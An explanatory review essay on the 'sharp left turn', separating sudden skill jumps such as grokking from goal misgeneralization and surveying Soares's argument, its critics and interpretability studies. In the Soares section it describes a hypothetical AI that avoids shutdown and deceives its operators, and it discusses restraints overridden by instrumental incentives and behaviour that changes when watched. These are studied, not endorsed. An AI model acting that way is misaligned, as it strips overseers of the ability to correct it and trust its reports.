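# Sudden skill gains and the failure of goals to generalize: which training experiments bear on the sharp left turn

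## Two claims about sudden change, and how to tell them apart

The sharp left turn is a hypothetical point at which an AI system's abilities spread to many new domains but its alignment, meaning the match between what it pursues and what its designers want, does not. Nate Soares named the idea in 2022 in *A central AI alignment problem* and predicted that sufficiently general systems would go this way by default. Around the same time, other researchers documented neural networks that acquire a skill suddenly, sometimes after a long stretch of training with no visible progress. A network can gain a skill suddenly and still do exactly what its designers want, so the two ideas need to be stated and tested separately, although people often cite sudden gains as evidence in discussions of the sharp left turn.

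### Training, testing and goals

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers in many small steps to improve the network's score on a set of examples or tasks. Engineers save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and testing a series of them shows roughly when the network gained a given ability.

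The training distribution is the range of situations that training draws on and how often each occurs. A held-out test uses new situations from the same distribution, so a network that has only memorised its examples will do badly on it. An out-of-distribution test uses situations of a different kind. Suppose a delivery drone trains only in a suburb of detached houses. A held-out test would send it to suburban addresses it has never visited, while an out-of-distribution test would send it to the old centre of a nearby city, where the lanes are narrow and the flats are behind courtyards.

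A network may have an ability that a particular test fails to bring out, which makes capability hard to define. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provisionally defines a system as capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better-worded instruction or a short burst of extra training, gets it to do the task well there. "A little" means little compared with learning the task from scratch. In what follows, "competence" means capability in this sense.

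A system's "goal", in the behavioural sense, is the objective that best predicts what the system does across situations. The term implies nothing about inner experience. Shah and colleagues similarly call behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well, without further tuning. They do not require the system to represent the goal internally or have any "desire" to pursue it.

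Several goals can fit the same behaviour. The drone designers' intended goal is for each parcel to reach its addressee, but the rule "leave the parcel at the door nearest the road" produces exactly the same flights in the suburb. That rule is a proxy goal, a different objective that leads to nearly the same behaviour in training.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a distinguishing situation, which is one where pursuing the proxy goal can give a worse result by the intended goal. The definition compares policies, which are complete rules for choosing actions. A situation is non-distinguishing if every policy that does as well as possible by the proxy goal also does as well as possible by the intended goal. It is distinguishing if at least one policy that does as well as possible by the proxy goal falls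 short of the best achievable score on the intended goal by more than a chosen margin *C*.

Their illustration is a mouse in a maze that is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. While the cheese is there, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn the same reward. If the cheese is moved, only "go to the cheese" earns it. Training in non-distinguishing situations therefore never discourages a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. If every suburban address is non-distinguishing, the drone's designers cannot find out which rule they have instilled by running a million more suburban flights.

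Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent keeps its capabilities in situations unlike its training but pursues a proxy instead of the intended goal (Langosco and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Shah and colleagues add that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, since otherwise its failure is one of capability. Their agent experiments include both kinds of failure. An agent whose view they flipped upside down got stuck, while an agent with a misleading guide skilfully navigated a route that lost it reward.

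The difference also affects how an engineer should repair a system. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcome of each action and one that scores those outcomes. Better predictions should make the system less clumsy in new situations. But if the scoring part has a systematic bias, better predictions also make the system more effective at bringing about the wrong outcomes. An engineer who treated every bad result as clumsiness could therefore make the system's behavior worse by improving its predictions.

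### The two claims

The skill-jump claim is that performance on a task can rise abruptly with training time or with scale, meaning the size of the model and the resources used to train it. Writers often call such a rise a phase transition, meaning a change in a network's behaviour or structure that is fast compared with the plateaus before and after it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for cases where a relatively small increase in scale or training time brings a qualitative change. It does not assume that behaviour and internal structure change at the same moment, or that either changes discontinuously. The best-known example over training time is grokking, in which a network's performance on held-out examples climbs long after it has fitted its training examples. The usual word for jumps that come with scale is "emergence", which CSET's *Emergent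 Abilities in Large Language Models* explains as abilities that arise suddenly and unpredictably as models grow.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) relays a caution from Bahri and colleagues that "phase transition" is a metaphor for a qualitative change of regime, because deep learning happens far from thermodynamic equilibrium. The metaphor does not concern goals.

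The goal-failure claim is that competence will generalize to new domains while the goals instilled in training will not. This is the core of the sharp left turn, and it does not specify how fast this happens. The Alignment Forum's glossary entry *Sharp Left Turn* describes capabilities that generalize across many domains as an AI trains, while alignment properties from earlier stages fail to generalize to those domains, but it gives no timescale. Soares does write of capabilities that "leap forward", and the word "sharp" also suggests suddenness, which probably explains much of the confusion.

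The two claims can be tested with different graphs. For the skill-jump claim, the graph plots a single performance score against training time or scale, and the question is how steeply the score rises. For the goal-failure claim, it plots both competence and fidelity to the intended goal against distance from the training distribution, and the question is whether fidelity falls while competence holds up. A steep rise on the first graph doesn't show whether fidelity and competence diverge on the second.

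The claims also differ in strength. A single well-measured case would establish that skills can rise abruptly. The claim that skills will generalize and goals will not is a forecast about systems that mostly do not exist yet, so experiments can only make it more or less likely.

Four versions of the imaginary drone show that neither claim implies the other. Each version trains only in the suburb, and its designers regularly test-fly it in the old town.

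| | The goal carries over | The goal does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| **Competence arrives gradually** | Crashes in the old town become a little rarer every week. Parcels for courtyard flats reach the people who live there. | Crashes become a little rarer every week. Parcels for courtyard flats pile up at the street door. |
| **Competence arrives abruptly** | The drone crashes on nearly every flight until week nine and hardly ever from week ten. Parcels for courtyard flats reach the people who live there. | The drone crashes on nearly every flight until week nine and hardly ever from week ten. Parcels for courtyard flats pile up at the street door. |

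The bottom-left drone has a skill jump and no goal failure. The top-right drone has a goal failure and no skill jump.

The speed of improvement still matters for oversight. If the drone improves gradually, complaints about missing parcels come in along the way, and people have time to investigate them before it is fit for wide use. With a sudden improvement, there could be thousands of competent but misdirected flights before the first complaint. In some networks, a jump in skill may also be causally linked to a change in goal. If the jump marks a switch to a different internal way of solving the task, the new solution might come with a different goal. But a steep performance curve does not test that separate hypothesis.

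### What an experiment has to measure

For a training experiment to bear directly on the goal-failure claim, it has to meet four conditions.

1. The experimenters score competence and goal separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that goal misgeneralization is often hard to tell from capability misgeneralization, and a single success rate mixes the two. Shah and colleagues ask their own examples to show bad behaviour in the new setting, capabilities that visibly survive there, and some non-trivial task on which the system scores close to the optimum. The near-optimal score is what stops an observer from reading a goal into random flailing.

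2. The test includes distinguishing situations. Without them a perfect score fits the intended goal and the proxy goal equally well, however far the test lies from training. Flying the drone in a foreign city would show nothing about its goal if that city consisted of detached houses.

3. The scores come from closely spaced checkpoints. A test of the finished network can reveal a gap between competence and goal, but it cannot date the gap or show whether it opened as competence spread.

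4. Competence rises in a domain not trained on. The claim concerns goals that fail to follow competence into new territory. If a network improves only on tests that resemble its training, its goals have had nowhere to follow.

Work on skills offers a precedent for the checkpoint condition. Barez and colleagues point out that a network's overall loss, the average error that training tries to reduce, can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly. Their example is a score for how much earlier text helps a language model predict, calculated as its prediction error at the 500th token (a word or piece of a word) minus its error at the 50th. When computed at every checkpoint, this score changes sharply within a short stretch of training, while the overall loss curve has only a small bump. If an average can hide the appearance or loss of a narrow skill, it can also hide a change of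 goal that affects only a few unusual situations.

The four conditions are demanding, but an experiment that meets only some of them can still support a different claim. An experiment with separate scores and distinguishing situations can establish that goal misgeneralization happens, even if it tests the system only once, at the end of training. Closely spaced checkpoints can support the skill-jump claim even with a single accuracy score. The condition about untrained domains can be met to different degrees. An old town is fairly similar to a suburb, while Soares has in mind systems that master physics or bioengineering without specific training for their most skilled feats. A result in a similar domain is some evidence about very different ones, though how much is open to dispute.

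The *Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* also holds that nobody can yet show conclusively that the known examples involve a learned goal of the suspected kind. Better scoring does not solve this problem. The behavioural sense of "goal" avoids part of it, because it requires only an objective that predicts the behaviour, but that prediction might fail in the next new setting.

### Five checkpoints of an imaginary drone

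Suppose the designers test five checkpoints of the drone on the same 1,000 old-town deliveries. At 900 of the addresses, the door nearest the road is the addressee's own. The other 100 are the distinguishing situations, courtyard flats where the nearest door to the road is not the addressee's. The competence score is the share of all flights that end with the parcel set down safely at some door. The goal score is the share of completed courtyard flights that reach the addressee. Plain accuracy is the share of all 1,000 parcels that reach the right person. All the numbers are invented.

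| Checkpoint | Competence score | Goal score | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 19.8% |
| 2 | 40% | 90% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 60% | 80% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 30% | 74.4% |
| 5 | 90% | 10% | 81.9% |

At the last checkpoint, the drone completes 90% of its flights, both to courtyard flats and to ordinary addresses. All 810 completed deliveries to ordinary addresses are correct, but only 9 of the 90 to courtyard flats are. Its accuracy is therefore 819 out of 1,000 parcels.

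Of the 181 parcels that went astray, 100 belong to flights that the drone did not complete and 81 to flights that it completed to the wrong door. A designer with only the accuracy column could not see this difference. They would see steady improvement that slows a little towards the end, and would probably order more training. More suburban practice could teach the drone to complete every flight, but accuracy would still stall near 90%. If a few practice flights to courtyard flats were enough to correct the last checkpoint's deliveries, then by the definition that Shah and colleagues use, the drone was already capable of the intended task and the failure was one of goal.

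Competence in this example rises by 20 points at a time and then by 10, while the goal score drops by 50 points between the third and fourth checkpoints. A researcher who looked for a phase transition in the accuracy curve would find none and might report that training had gone smoothly. The goal scores are also limited by small samples early in training. At the first checkpoint, the drone completes only 20 courtyard flights, so its 90% score represents 18 of 20 parcels. Goals are hardest to measure while competence is still low, which is also when a designer would most like to know them.

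If the goal score were instead 10% at all five checkpoints, plain accuracy would be 18.2%, 36.4%, 54.6%, 72.8% and 81.9%, always within about four points of the table's values. In this version, the drone followed the street-door rule from the first checkpoint and growing competence only exposed it, whereas in the original the rule took over partway through training. Both versions have the same scores at the last checkpoint, so telling them apart requires goal scores from earlier checkpoints.

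## The argument that competence spreads while goals do not

The drone ended up with a proxy goal because its designers' suburb happened to contain no address that would have exposed it. Soares expects alignment to fail by default in any AI whose abilities spread far enough, however varied its training was. His post is an informal essay, but its argument can be stated as four premises and a conclusion.

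1. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because those lessons rest on a simple logical structure.
2. These shared lessons leave open which objective the thinking serves.
3. Nothing of similar strength pulls the objective towards the one that the designers intend.
4. A system that thinks well has practical reasons to get round the restraints it learned in training, such as a readiness to accept shutdown.

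The conclusion is that when competence spreads to new domains, the intended goal and the restraints will not spread with it unless the designers have found a technical way to ensure that they do.

Soares explains the shared lessons by comparison with arithmetic. If four people pool their bags of apples and two people divide them up, the result follows a few simple laws that also govern countless other sums, so practice on almost any of these sums teaches the same arithmetic. He thinks accurate reasoning and effective planning have a similar common core, which he pictures as an "attractor well", a hollow that a system tends to slide further into once it gets near the edge. The system's objective is a "free parameter" of the well, meaning that good reasoning works with many different objectives, just as skill at planning routes is useful to both a courier and a burglar.

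He then imagines a team called OpenMind, which trains AIs in many video games and simulations to pursue an objective described in English. The team trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for leaving the world mostly undisturbed. The AIs also learn to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. All seems well until one system starts to work far outside its training. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this lesson survives because accurate beliefs help with nearly any objective, but the lesson about shutdown does not. The system starts to avoid being switched off, and to deceive its operators where that helps, because it can achieve very little once switched off. Researchers call such a reason instrumental, meaning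 that the system need not value survival for its own sake.

### The evolution analogy

Soares's central analogy is human evolution, in which abilities grew enough to take people to the Moon while motives stayed roughly the same. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an individual's success in passing on its genes, through its own offspring or through relatives who share them. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and both habits served fitness without the apes having to understand it. Humans can understand fitness, but they did not start to eat and have sex for its sake, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. Soares adds that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but hardly anyone wants to rewire their brain so that they enjoy a good meal only to the extent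 that it helps them reproduce.

Byrnes (2025) notes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that fitness is a relative measure, so a species' average fitness is fixed by definition and selection cannot raise it. It is more accurate to say that selection made each individual roughly as good as it could be at spreading its genes, given what the rest of the species was doing.

Some critics also deny that the human case is a failure. As Byrnes summarises them, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace point out that humanity has not died out, that most people still want children to some degree, and that our descendants might one day settle the universe. Byrnes thinks this dispute has no answer, because evolution had no intention to check the outcome against. Suppose future medicine replaces DNA with a sturdier molecule. An imaginary designer who wanted people to spread their DNA would call this a failure, while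 one who wanted them to spread hereditary material of any sort would call it a success, yet both would have built the same ancient humans. AI training differs from evolution in that developers can say what they intended.

### What Soares would accept as evidence

A sharp left turn does not require recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to become more intelligent. Soares says in a footnote that self-improvement is one possible route, but that humans far surpass other animals without being able to redesign their own minds. He is referring to intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous, which humans have and chimpanzees lack.

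In another footnote, he says in advance that a language model answering moral questions as well as it answers other questions would be little evidence either way about the difficulty of alignment. He observes that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but sees this as no particular reason to think that a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence would be more willing than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive for the sake of fitness.

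A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He doesn't specify the thresholds, saying only that he hopes to recognise them when he sees them. Full superintelligence without a sharp left turn would also convince him, but too late to be useful. He concedes that sceptics of his model are liable to remain sceptical until it is too late, which he calls inconvenient.

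A forecast of reassuring results right up to the failure is very hard to test as a whole, but its premises are easier to test. An experimenter can check whether networks with the same training end up with different goals, or whether a system drops a restraint once it interferes with the system's goals. Neither result would settle what happens in a system that masters bioengineering, but each would make part of the argument more or less believable.

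### Where abruptness enters

None of the four premises concerns speed. Soares does think the change will be sharp, and he cites the sudden lead over other animals that machines gave humans in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. But by the same argument, a system that became generally competent slowly would still end up with the wrong objective.

Later in 2022, researchers trying to make the threat model more concrete made the same distinction. They separated the claim that capabilities will generalize to many domains from the claim that alignment techniques that used to work will fail during this transition, and added a third claim that people will be unable to intervene. They listed a discrete phase transition in capabilities, which would increase the risk, as an optional sub-claim.

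They also suggested how such a jump could happen. A system might improve steadily at many skills while the lack of one skill holds the others back. Their leading example is situational awareness, an AI's understanding of its place in the world and of how people train and deploy it. An AI that could already plan well might make much better plans as soon as it had this knowledge. Its competence would rise steeply, but nothing in this mechanism would change its goal.

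Speed still matters for oversight, as it did with the drone, because slow change gives people warning, whereas their extrapolations fail in a sudden transition. A commenter under Soares's post points out that gradual gains would also let developers supply corrective training data as soon as a system began to misbehave in new situations. The same commenter cautions that beyond some level of ability, people may no longer be able to tell whether an output is good, and that a less cautious developer could increase capabilities regardless. The 2022 breakdown likewise includes a slow version of the disaster, in which people notice the problem but fail to solve it in time.

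In one version of the argument, a sudden transition could itself change the goal. Mikhail Samin, in a review of Soares's post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a network trained by reward, or reinforcement learning. The network starts as a loose set of heuristics that together roughly pursue some goals. A coherent agent, which plans consistently towards its goals, would earn more reward, so training pushes the network towards becoming one. Samin suggests that this might happen gradually, or that the network might switch suddenly, somewhat as networks do when they grok. Either way, the agent stores its goals in a different form from the old heuristics, and training favours it for its performance, so nothing in the process carries the old goals across.

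Samin admits that he has not worked on the problem and does not understand it well, and he reports no experiment. His account also implies, though he does not say so, that the new agent must earn at least as much reward as the heuristics it displaces. It therefore cannot behave worse during training in any way that would lower its reward. If the goal did change at the switch, the difference would show mainly in situations where the old and new goals lead to different behavior.

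### Revealed, replaced or overridden

Soares writes that a system's alignment properties "are revealed to be shallow" and that instrumental incentives will override them. Samin describes goals that disappear along with the heuristics that held them. These are different ways for a goal to fail, and they would lead to different observations.

| Failure | What happens | What tests should find |
|---|---|---|
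| **Revealed** | The system has pursued a proxy goal all along, and new situations expose it. | Goal scores in distinguishing situations are poor at every checkpoint that is competent enough to test. They do not drop when skill jumps. |
| **Replaced** | A new internal solution takes over and brings a different goal. | Goal scores are good before the switch and poor after it. The network's internal structure changes at about the same time. |
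| **Overridden** | The system still has the restraint it learned, but an instrumental incentive outweighs it. | The restraint holds where it costs the system little and fails where it costs a lot. It fails more often in systems that plan better. |

A proxy can stay hidden because good training performance does not determine how a network works. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and will then generalize differently. It concludes that standard testing cannot sufficiently assure the safety of widely deployed general systems. If a hidden proxy is the only problem, though, a designer can in principle find it early by building test situations where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior.

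Early tests do not help if a later solution replaces the goal, because the checkpoint that passed them is in effect a different system from the one people later use. Samin's reasoning also suggests that repeated training runs might end with different goals, since training does not select between goals that produce equal performance.

A test for whether a system overrides its restraints has to give the system something to gain by doing so. A shutdown drill during a pointless task would show very little. Soares also expects deception wherever it is useful, so experimenters would need to compare the system's behavior with and without signs that someone is watching.

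A sudden drop in goal scores could mean that a system's goal was replaced, but it could also reflect a gain in planning ability with no change of goal. The system might have had an incentive to break a rule long before it could work out how. Evidence about the network's internal structure could help distinguish these cases. The two failures can also occur together, as when a new solution introduces an objective that conflicts with a restraint from earlier training.

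### Where the gains in competence come from

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human abilities took off for reasons peculiar to evolution. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only small changes in the species' genes carry over. Human culture allowed people to pass on more of what they learned. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. He estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn passes into culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

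AI developers have no comparable reserve of wasted learning to draw on. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than spreading it across millions of short-lived learners whose knowledge they discard. To repeat the human case, Pope writes, a developer would have to build an inner learning process whose own training objective did not include human values, give it around a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and then let it run without supervision.

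Pope also objects to the lesson about goals. He argues that each person's brain starts learning afresh in the surroundings it is born into, so ancestral and modern humans are the results of separate training runs on different data, not one trained system moved to a new environment. If he is right, human history contains no out-of-distribution test of a trained system and is not an example of goal misgeneralization. The separation is less clean than he suggests, since adults meet new technologies after many of their values have formed, but his objection still weakens the inference from condoms to AI.

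Soares had already addressed a related objection in a follow-up post. He attributes it to Vivek Hebbar and warns that his summary may be poor. The objection is that every training update teaches a system a little about how to achieve things and a little about what to achieve, so with a good enough training signal, a developer could keep training until the system was both capable and aligned. Soares replies that many gains in ability will not come from training updates. Much of what modern humans can do is stored in their culture and textbooks rather than their genomes. An AI could similarly build on its own discoveries, without training updates to correct its goals.

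Pope and Soares both credit culture with the leap in human abilities, but they draw different lessons from it. Pope thinks culture gave humans a one-time escape from a bottleneck that AI training does not have, while Soares thinks it let humans keep improving without carrying any information about the original objective. Which lesson applies to AI depends on how much of future AI's progress will happen outside the training that its developers control.

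Pope accepts that AI could improve very quickly, either because AIs contribute to AI research or because they seek out new training data, but he expects alignment techniques to survive this in most cases. As evidence, he lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects no catastrophic interference between any pair of them. He thinks a method of training on human feedback developed for one recipe for scaling up models should transfer fairly well to a better recipe. He makes an exception for techniques that depend on a model's internal details, and proposes that researchers pick pairs from his lists at random and measure the interference.

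That would be a useful experiment, but most of the advances on his list make training cheaper or more stable. One is a way to run models with 8-bit numbers. Such a change is unlikely to give a model new aims, so compatibility with changes like this is weak evidence about an AI that opens up whole new domains. Pope is more worried about AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data, because he thinks models get their values much more from data than from architecture.

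### Whether anything pulls the objective the right way

Millidge (2024) argues the opposite of Soares in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. He argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so the ability to judge should generalize further. One of his reasons is that reward models, which developers often use to predict how people would rate an output when training a language model on human feedback, are often much smaller and easier to train than the models that produce the outputs. Byrnes illustrates the same idea by saying that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is quite sure that he is against it. People could similarly give an AI preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do.

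The evidence from reward models is weaker than it looks. A reward model is often a small addition to a large language model, and it needs little training of its own because it uses features the large model has already learned. The evidence does suggest that a system which knows a great deal about the world can learn to recognise human preferences with little extra effort.

Recognising a preference is different from acting on it. Soares considers the suggestion that an AI could easily grasp that killing everyone is bad. He grants that some concepts are simpler than others, but asks how anyone would get such a concept to govern the AI's behaviour after its capabilities spread. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from late 2025, similarly describes the task as getting models to behave well for the right reasons, so that people can trust them in situations that people cannot check.

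A comment under Kumar's *Will Capabilities Generalise More?* (2022) shows how little a correction may reveal about those reasons. An AI says it hates dogs, then denies having said so, and the trainer penalises the lie. The AI may have learned to be honest wherever a human would lie, or it may have learned a quite different rule that happens to give the same answer.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire, defends Soares's asymmetry. It argues that developers never fully understand their training environments, but that this does limited harm to capabilities because nearly any environment teaches some general skill. A developer who meant to train a model on weather data and accidentally used Spanish Wikipedia would still end up with a more knowledgeable model. Values need a much more precise signal. The essay also suggests that training may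 select against the intended values. An AI with real empathy might spend time wondering whether ten million calculus problems were worth doing, and lose out to a stranger kind of AI that just solved them.

The same essay compares two small flaws that remain after training to argue that the external world corrects a model's beliefs but not its goals. Suppose a model has picked up the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with the digit 2. When it uses the rule to design a bridge, the simulation goes wrong, and the model has every reason to find and fix the mistake. Suppose another model has learned to be nice but also to make people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice this tendency, but no simulation fails as a result. Whether it tries to change depends on what it already values, and that includes the tendency itself.

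This is a good argument against the idea that flaws in an AI's values will go away on their own. It does not show that the initial flaws will be large or that developers will be unable to correct them. The essay offers thought experiments on these points but no measurements.

Vanessa Kosoy argues in a comment under Soares's post that a well-designed AI would start from a better position than humans did. Evolution selected whole patterns of behaviour by their results. The developers of an AI that plans with an explicit model of the world can select the model, a reward function and a plan separately. The AI can also test its plan inside the model on situations that never occurred in training. Kosoy says this design inherently makes alignment generalize better, though not nearly enough to solve the problem. The reward function remains the weak point, because human preferences are complex and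 the data about them may contain systematic errors. She proposes that the AI learn the user's preferences directly from the user's past behaviour, which would also leave it no way to change the evidence in its favour.

### Whether good reasoning brings resistance with it

In another comment under the post, Richard Ngo questions the step from competent thinking to resistance. He grants that solving scientific problems has a common logic, as does pursuing goals coherently, which includes avoiding shutdown. But he asks why an AI should not learn something close to the first well before the second. He uses physics to show how two abilities could share a structure and still develop at very different times. Matter and energy are equivalent at a deep level, so someone before the industrial revolution might have wrongly predicted that people who mastered enormous amounts of energy would soon create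 enormous amounts of matter. In fact, even a small quantity of matter takes a huge amount of energy to make.

If Ngo is right, there could be a period in which AIs do superhuman science and still accept correction, and developers could use those AIs to work on alignment. Byrnes reports an answer Soares gave in a 2023 discussion with Holden Karnofsky. Soares argued that an AI has to think about its own thinking to work out new things, and that this leads it to reflect on itself and rethink its goals. Byrnes is unsure whether to accept this, and says he would want to know exactly how the AI works and how it gained the ability. Ngo's question is about timing, and a theoretical link between reasoning and self-reflection does not show how long that period would last.

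### How much the AI does unsupervised

Byrnes traces much of the dispute to different assumptions about autonomy. He says open-ended progress has three ingredients: new ideas, a way to select the good ones, and the accumulation of further ideas on top of those. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense. Byrnes thinks Pope explains the transmission of ideas well but leaves out selection and accumulation.

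He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and replaces it with a fictional designer called Ev. Ev gives humans their learning ability and innate drives 100,000 years ago, tests them in the Africa of that time, and comes back in 2025. Humans still like sweet food and exploration, as she planned, but they have invented ice cream and video games, and they take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. They created this new situation themselves, by learning. An AI that kept making discoveries would likewise keep moving away from the conditions in which its developers had tested it.

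On this account, both sides could be right about different systems. If people review and give feedback on each new idea, their preferences can guide an AI well beyond what either could do alone, as Millidge expects. If the AI runs through the cycle by itself, experiments and logic will keep correcting its beliefs, but nothing will correct its motives. Byrnes leans towards pessimism because he expects developers to build AIs that run through the cycle by themselves. He takes seriously the reply that developers could do better than Ev, who did not supervise her creations and had no tools for inspecting their minds, but he doubts that any current plan would keep working through repeated changes in how an AI understands the world.

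Byrnes also uses "sharp left turn" for the arrival of open-ended autonomous learning, which he would bet takes longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. Writing in early 2025, he judged that publicly available models did not yet have much of this ability, so their good behaviour could not settle the argument. One reader replied that capabilities seemed likely to grow smoothly with computing power, which would let developers learn from each generation of models before building the next. Byrnes answered that over the past 100,000 years people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains, which did not grow in size. A smooth relation between computing power and performance would therefore not rule out the kind of change he has in mind.

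## Sudden gains in skill during training and with scale

Average performance mostly grows smoothly with computing power, as one of Byrnes's readers expected capabilities to do. But researchers have also recorded skills that stay near zero for a long stretch of training and then become nearly perfect, and skills that only the larger models in a family have. The clearest cases come from small networks, because researchers can test them at many points in training and sometimes work out exactly how they solve a task.

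### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, arithmetic in which counting on from 96 leads back to 0, as a clock goes from 12 to 1. They trained the network on half of the equations in the table and tested it on the other half. Each number was a separate symbol with no internal structure, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations.

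The model got nearly all its training equations right within 1,000 steps. On the held-out equations, it made very little progress until about 100,000 steps and got nearly all of them right only after about a million.

The researchers chose the settings for this run to emphasise how late generalization can begin. They left out weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training and helped their networks generalize from less data. The long delay was typical only when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize. With more data, the scores on training and held-out equations rose more closely together.

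The usual graph of grokking also exaggerates how sudden it is, because it plots training steps on a logarithmic axis, where the stretch from 100,000 to a million steps is only as wide as the stretch from 100 to 1,000. Accuracy could have taken up to 900,000 steps of a million-step run to climb from near zero to near perfect. These figures are rounded to powers of ten, so the steepest part of the climb may have been much shorter.

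Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and outside neural networks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression, a statistical method that predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of inputs. Nobody would say that a linear regression has changed its goal, so a delayed jump in performance is not by itself evidence that a network's goal has changed.

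### How one network learned to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished network adds *a* and *b* in four steps.

1. It places each number on a circle, by calculating the cosine and sine of *wa* and *wb*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and *k* is a whole number, called a frequency, that sets how far round the circle each unit moves. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
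2. It combines the two positions into the position of the sum, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For every possible answer *c* from 0 to 112, it calculates cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
4. It adds up the results for the five frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

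The sum 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113. At frequency 14 alone, the correct answer, 7, scores 1, and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. Summed over all five frequencies with equal weights, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores about 1.4. The network needs several frequencies because each one alone gives some wrong answers nearly the same score as the correct one, and those wrong answers differ from one frequency to another.

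Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Without the key frequencies, performance fell to chance. When they deleted everything except the key frequencies, the network did slightly better than it had with its full output.

They then looked back through training with two measures of hidden progress. Restricted loss is the network's error when its output keeps only the five key frequencies, so it falls as the circle method improves. Excluded loss is the error on training sums when the output lacks those frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

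For the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training set, the network memorised its training sums and did not use the key frequencies. From epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, the ordinary loss stayed flat on both training and held-out sums, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network gradually switched from memory to the circle method. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, and the error on held-out sums suddenly dropped, although the circle method that made this drop possible was already in place.

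The last phase took 4,600 epochs and followed 8,000 epochs of hidden progress. On a logarithmic axis, the last phase would look about a fifth as wide as the phase before it, though it lasted more than half as long.

Neither measure could have warned anyone of the jump, because a researcher can calculate them only after learning which five frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues also say that they have no general way to predict when a jump will happen. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) tries to explain why such frequencies reliably emerge from a random start. It attributes them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the network's initial values give some features a head start over others.

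### Slow representations and a fast readout

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) look for hidden progress without first working out a network's algorithm. They divide the network into an encoder, which turns each input into a list of numbers called a representation, and a readout, the final layer, which turns the representation into an answer. They argue that both parts learn throughout training but the readout learns faster, so it adapts to the training examples before the representations are good enough for correct answers on new ones. Accuracy on new examples rises sharply once the encoder catches up.

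One way to measure the encoder's progress is to project its representations at random into fewer and fewer dimensions, and find the smallest number at which flat boundaries can still separate the network's categories at least half the time. A lower number means the representations are better organised. By this measure, across three tasks including modular addition, roughly 20 to 80% of the total improvement on training examples came before accuracy on held-out examples began to rise. For improvement on the held-out examples, the range was 5 to 50%.

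These results count against the strict version of an earlier theory, in which the encoder barely changes until grokking begins. But the range starts at 5%, so in some cases almost all of the improvement on new examples came during or after the jump.

Chou and colleagues also tested whether changes to the readout favoured training examples over held-out ones. This bias typically peaked after the network had mastered its training set but before grokking began, and then faded. It was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok.

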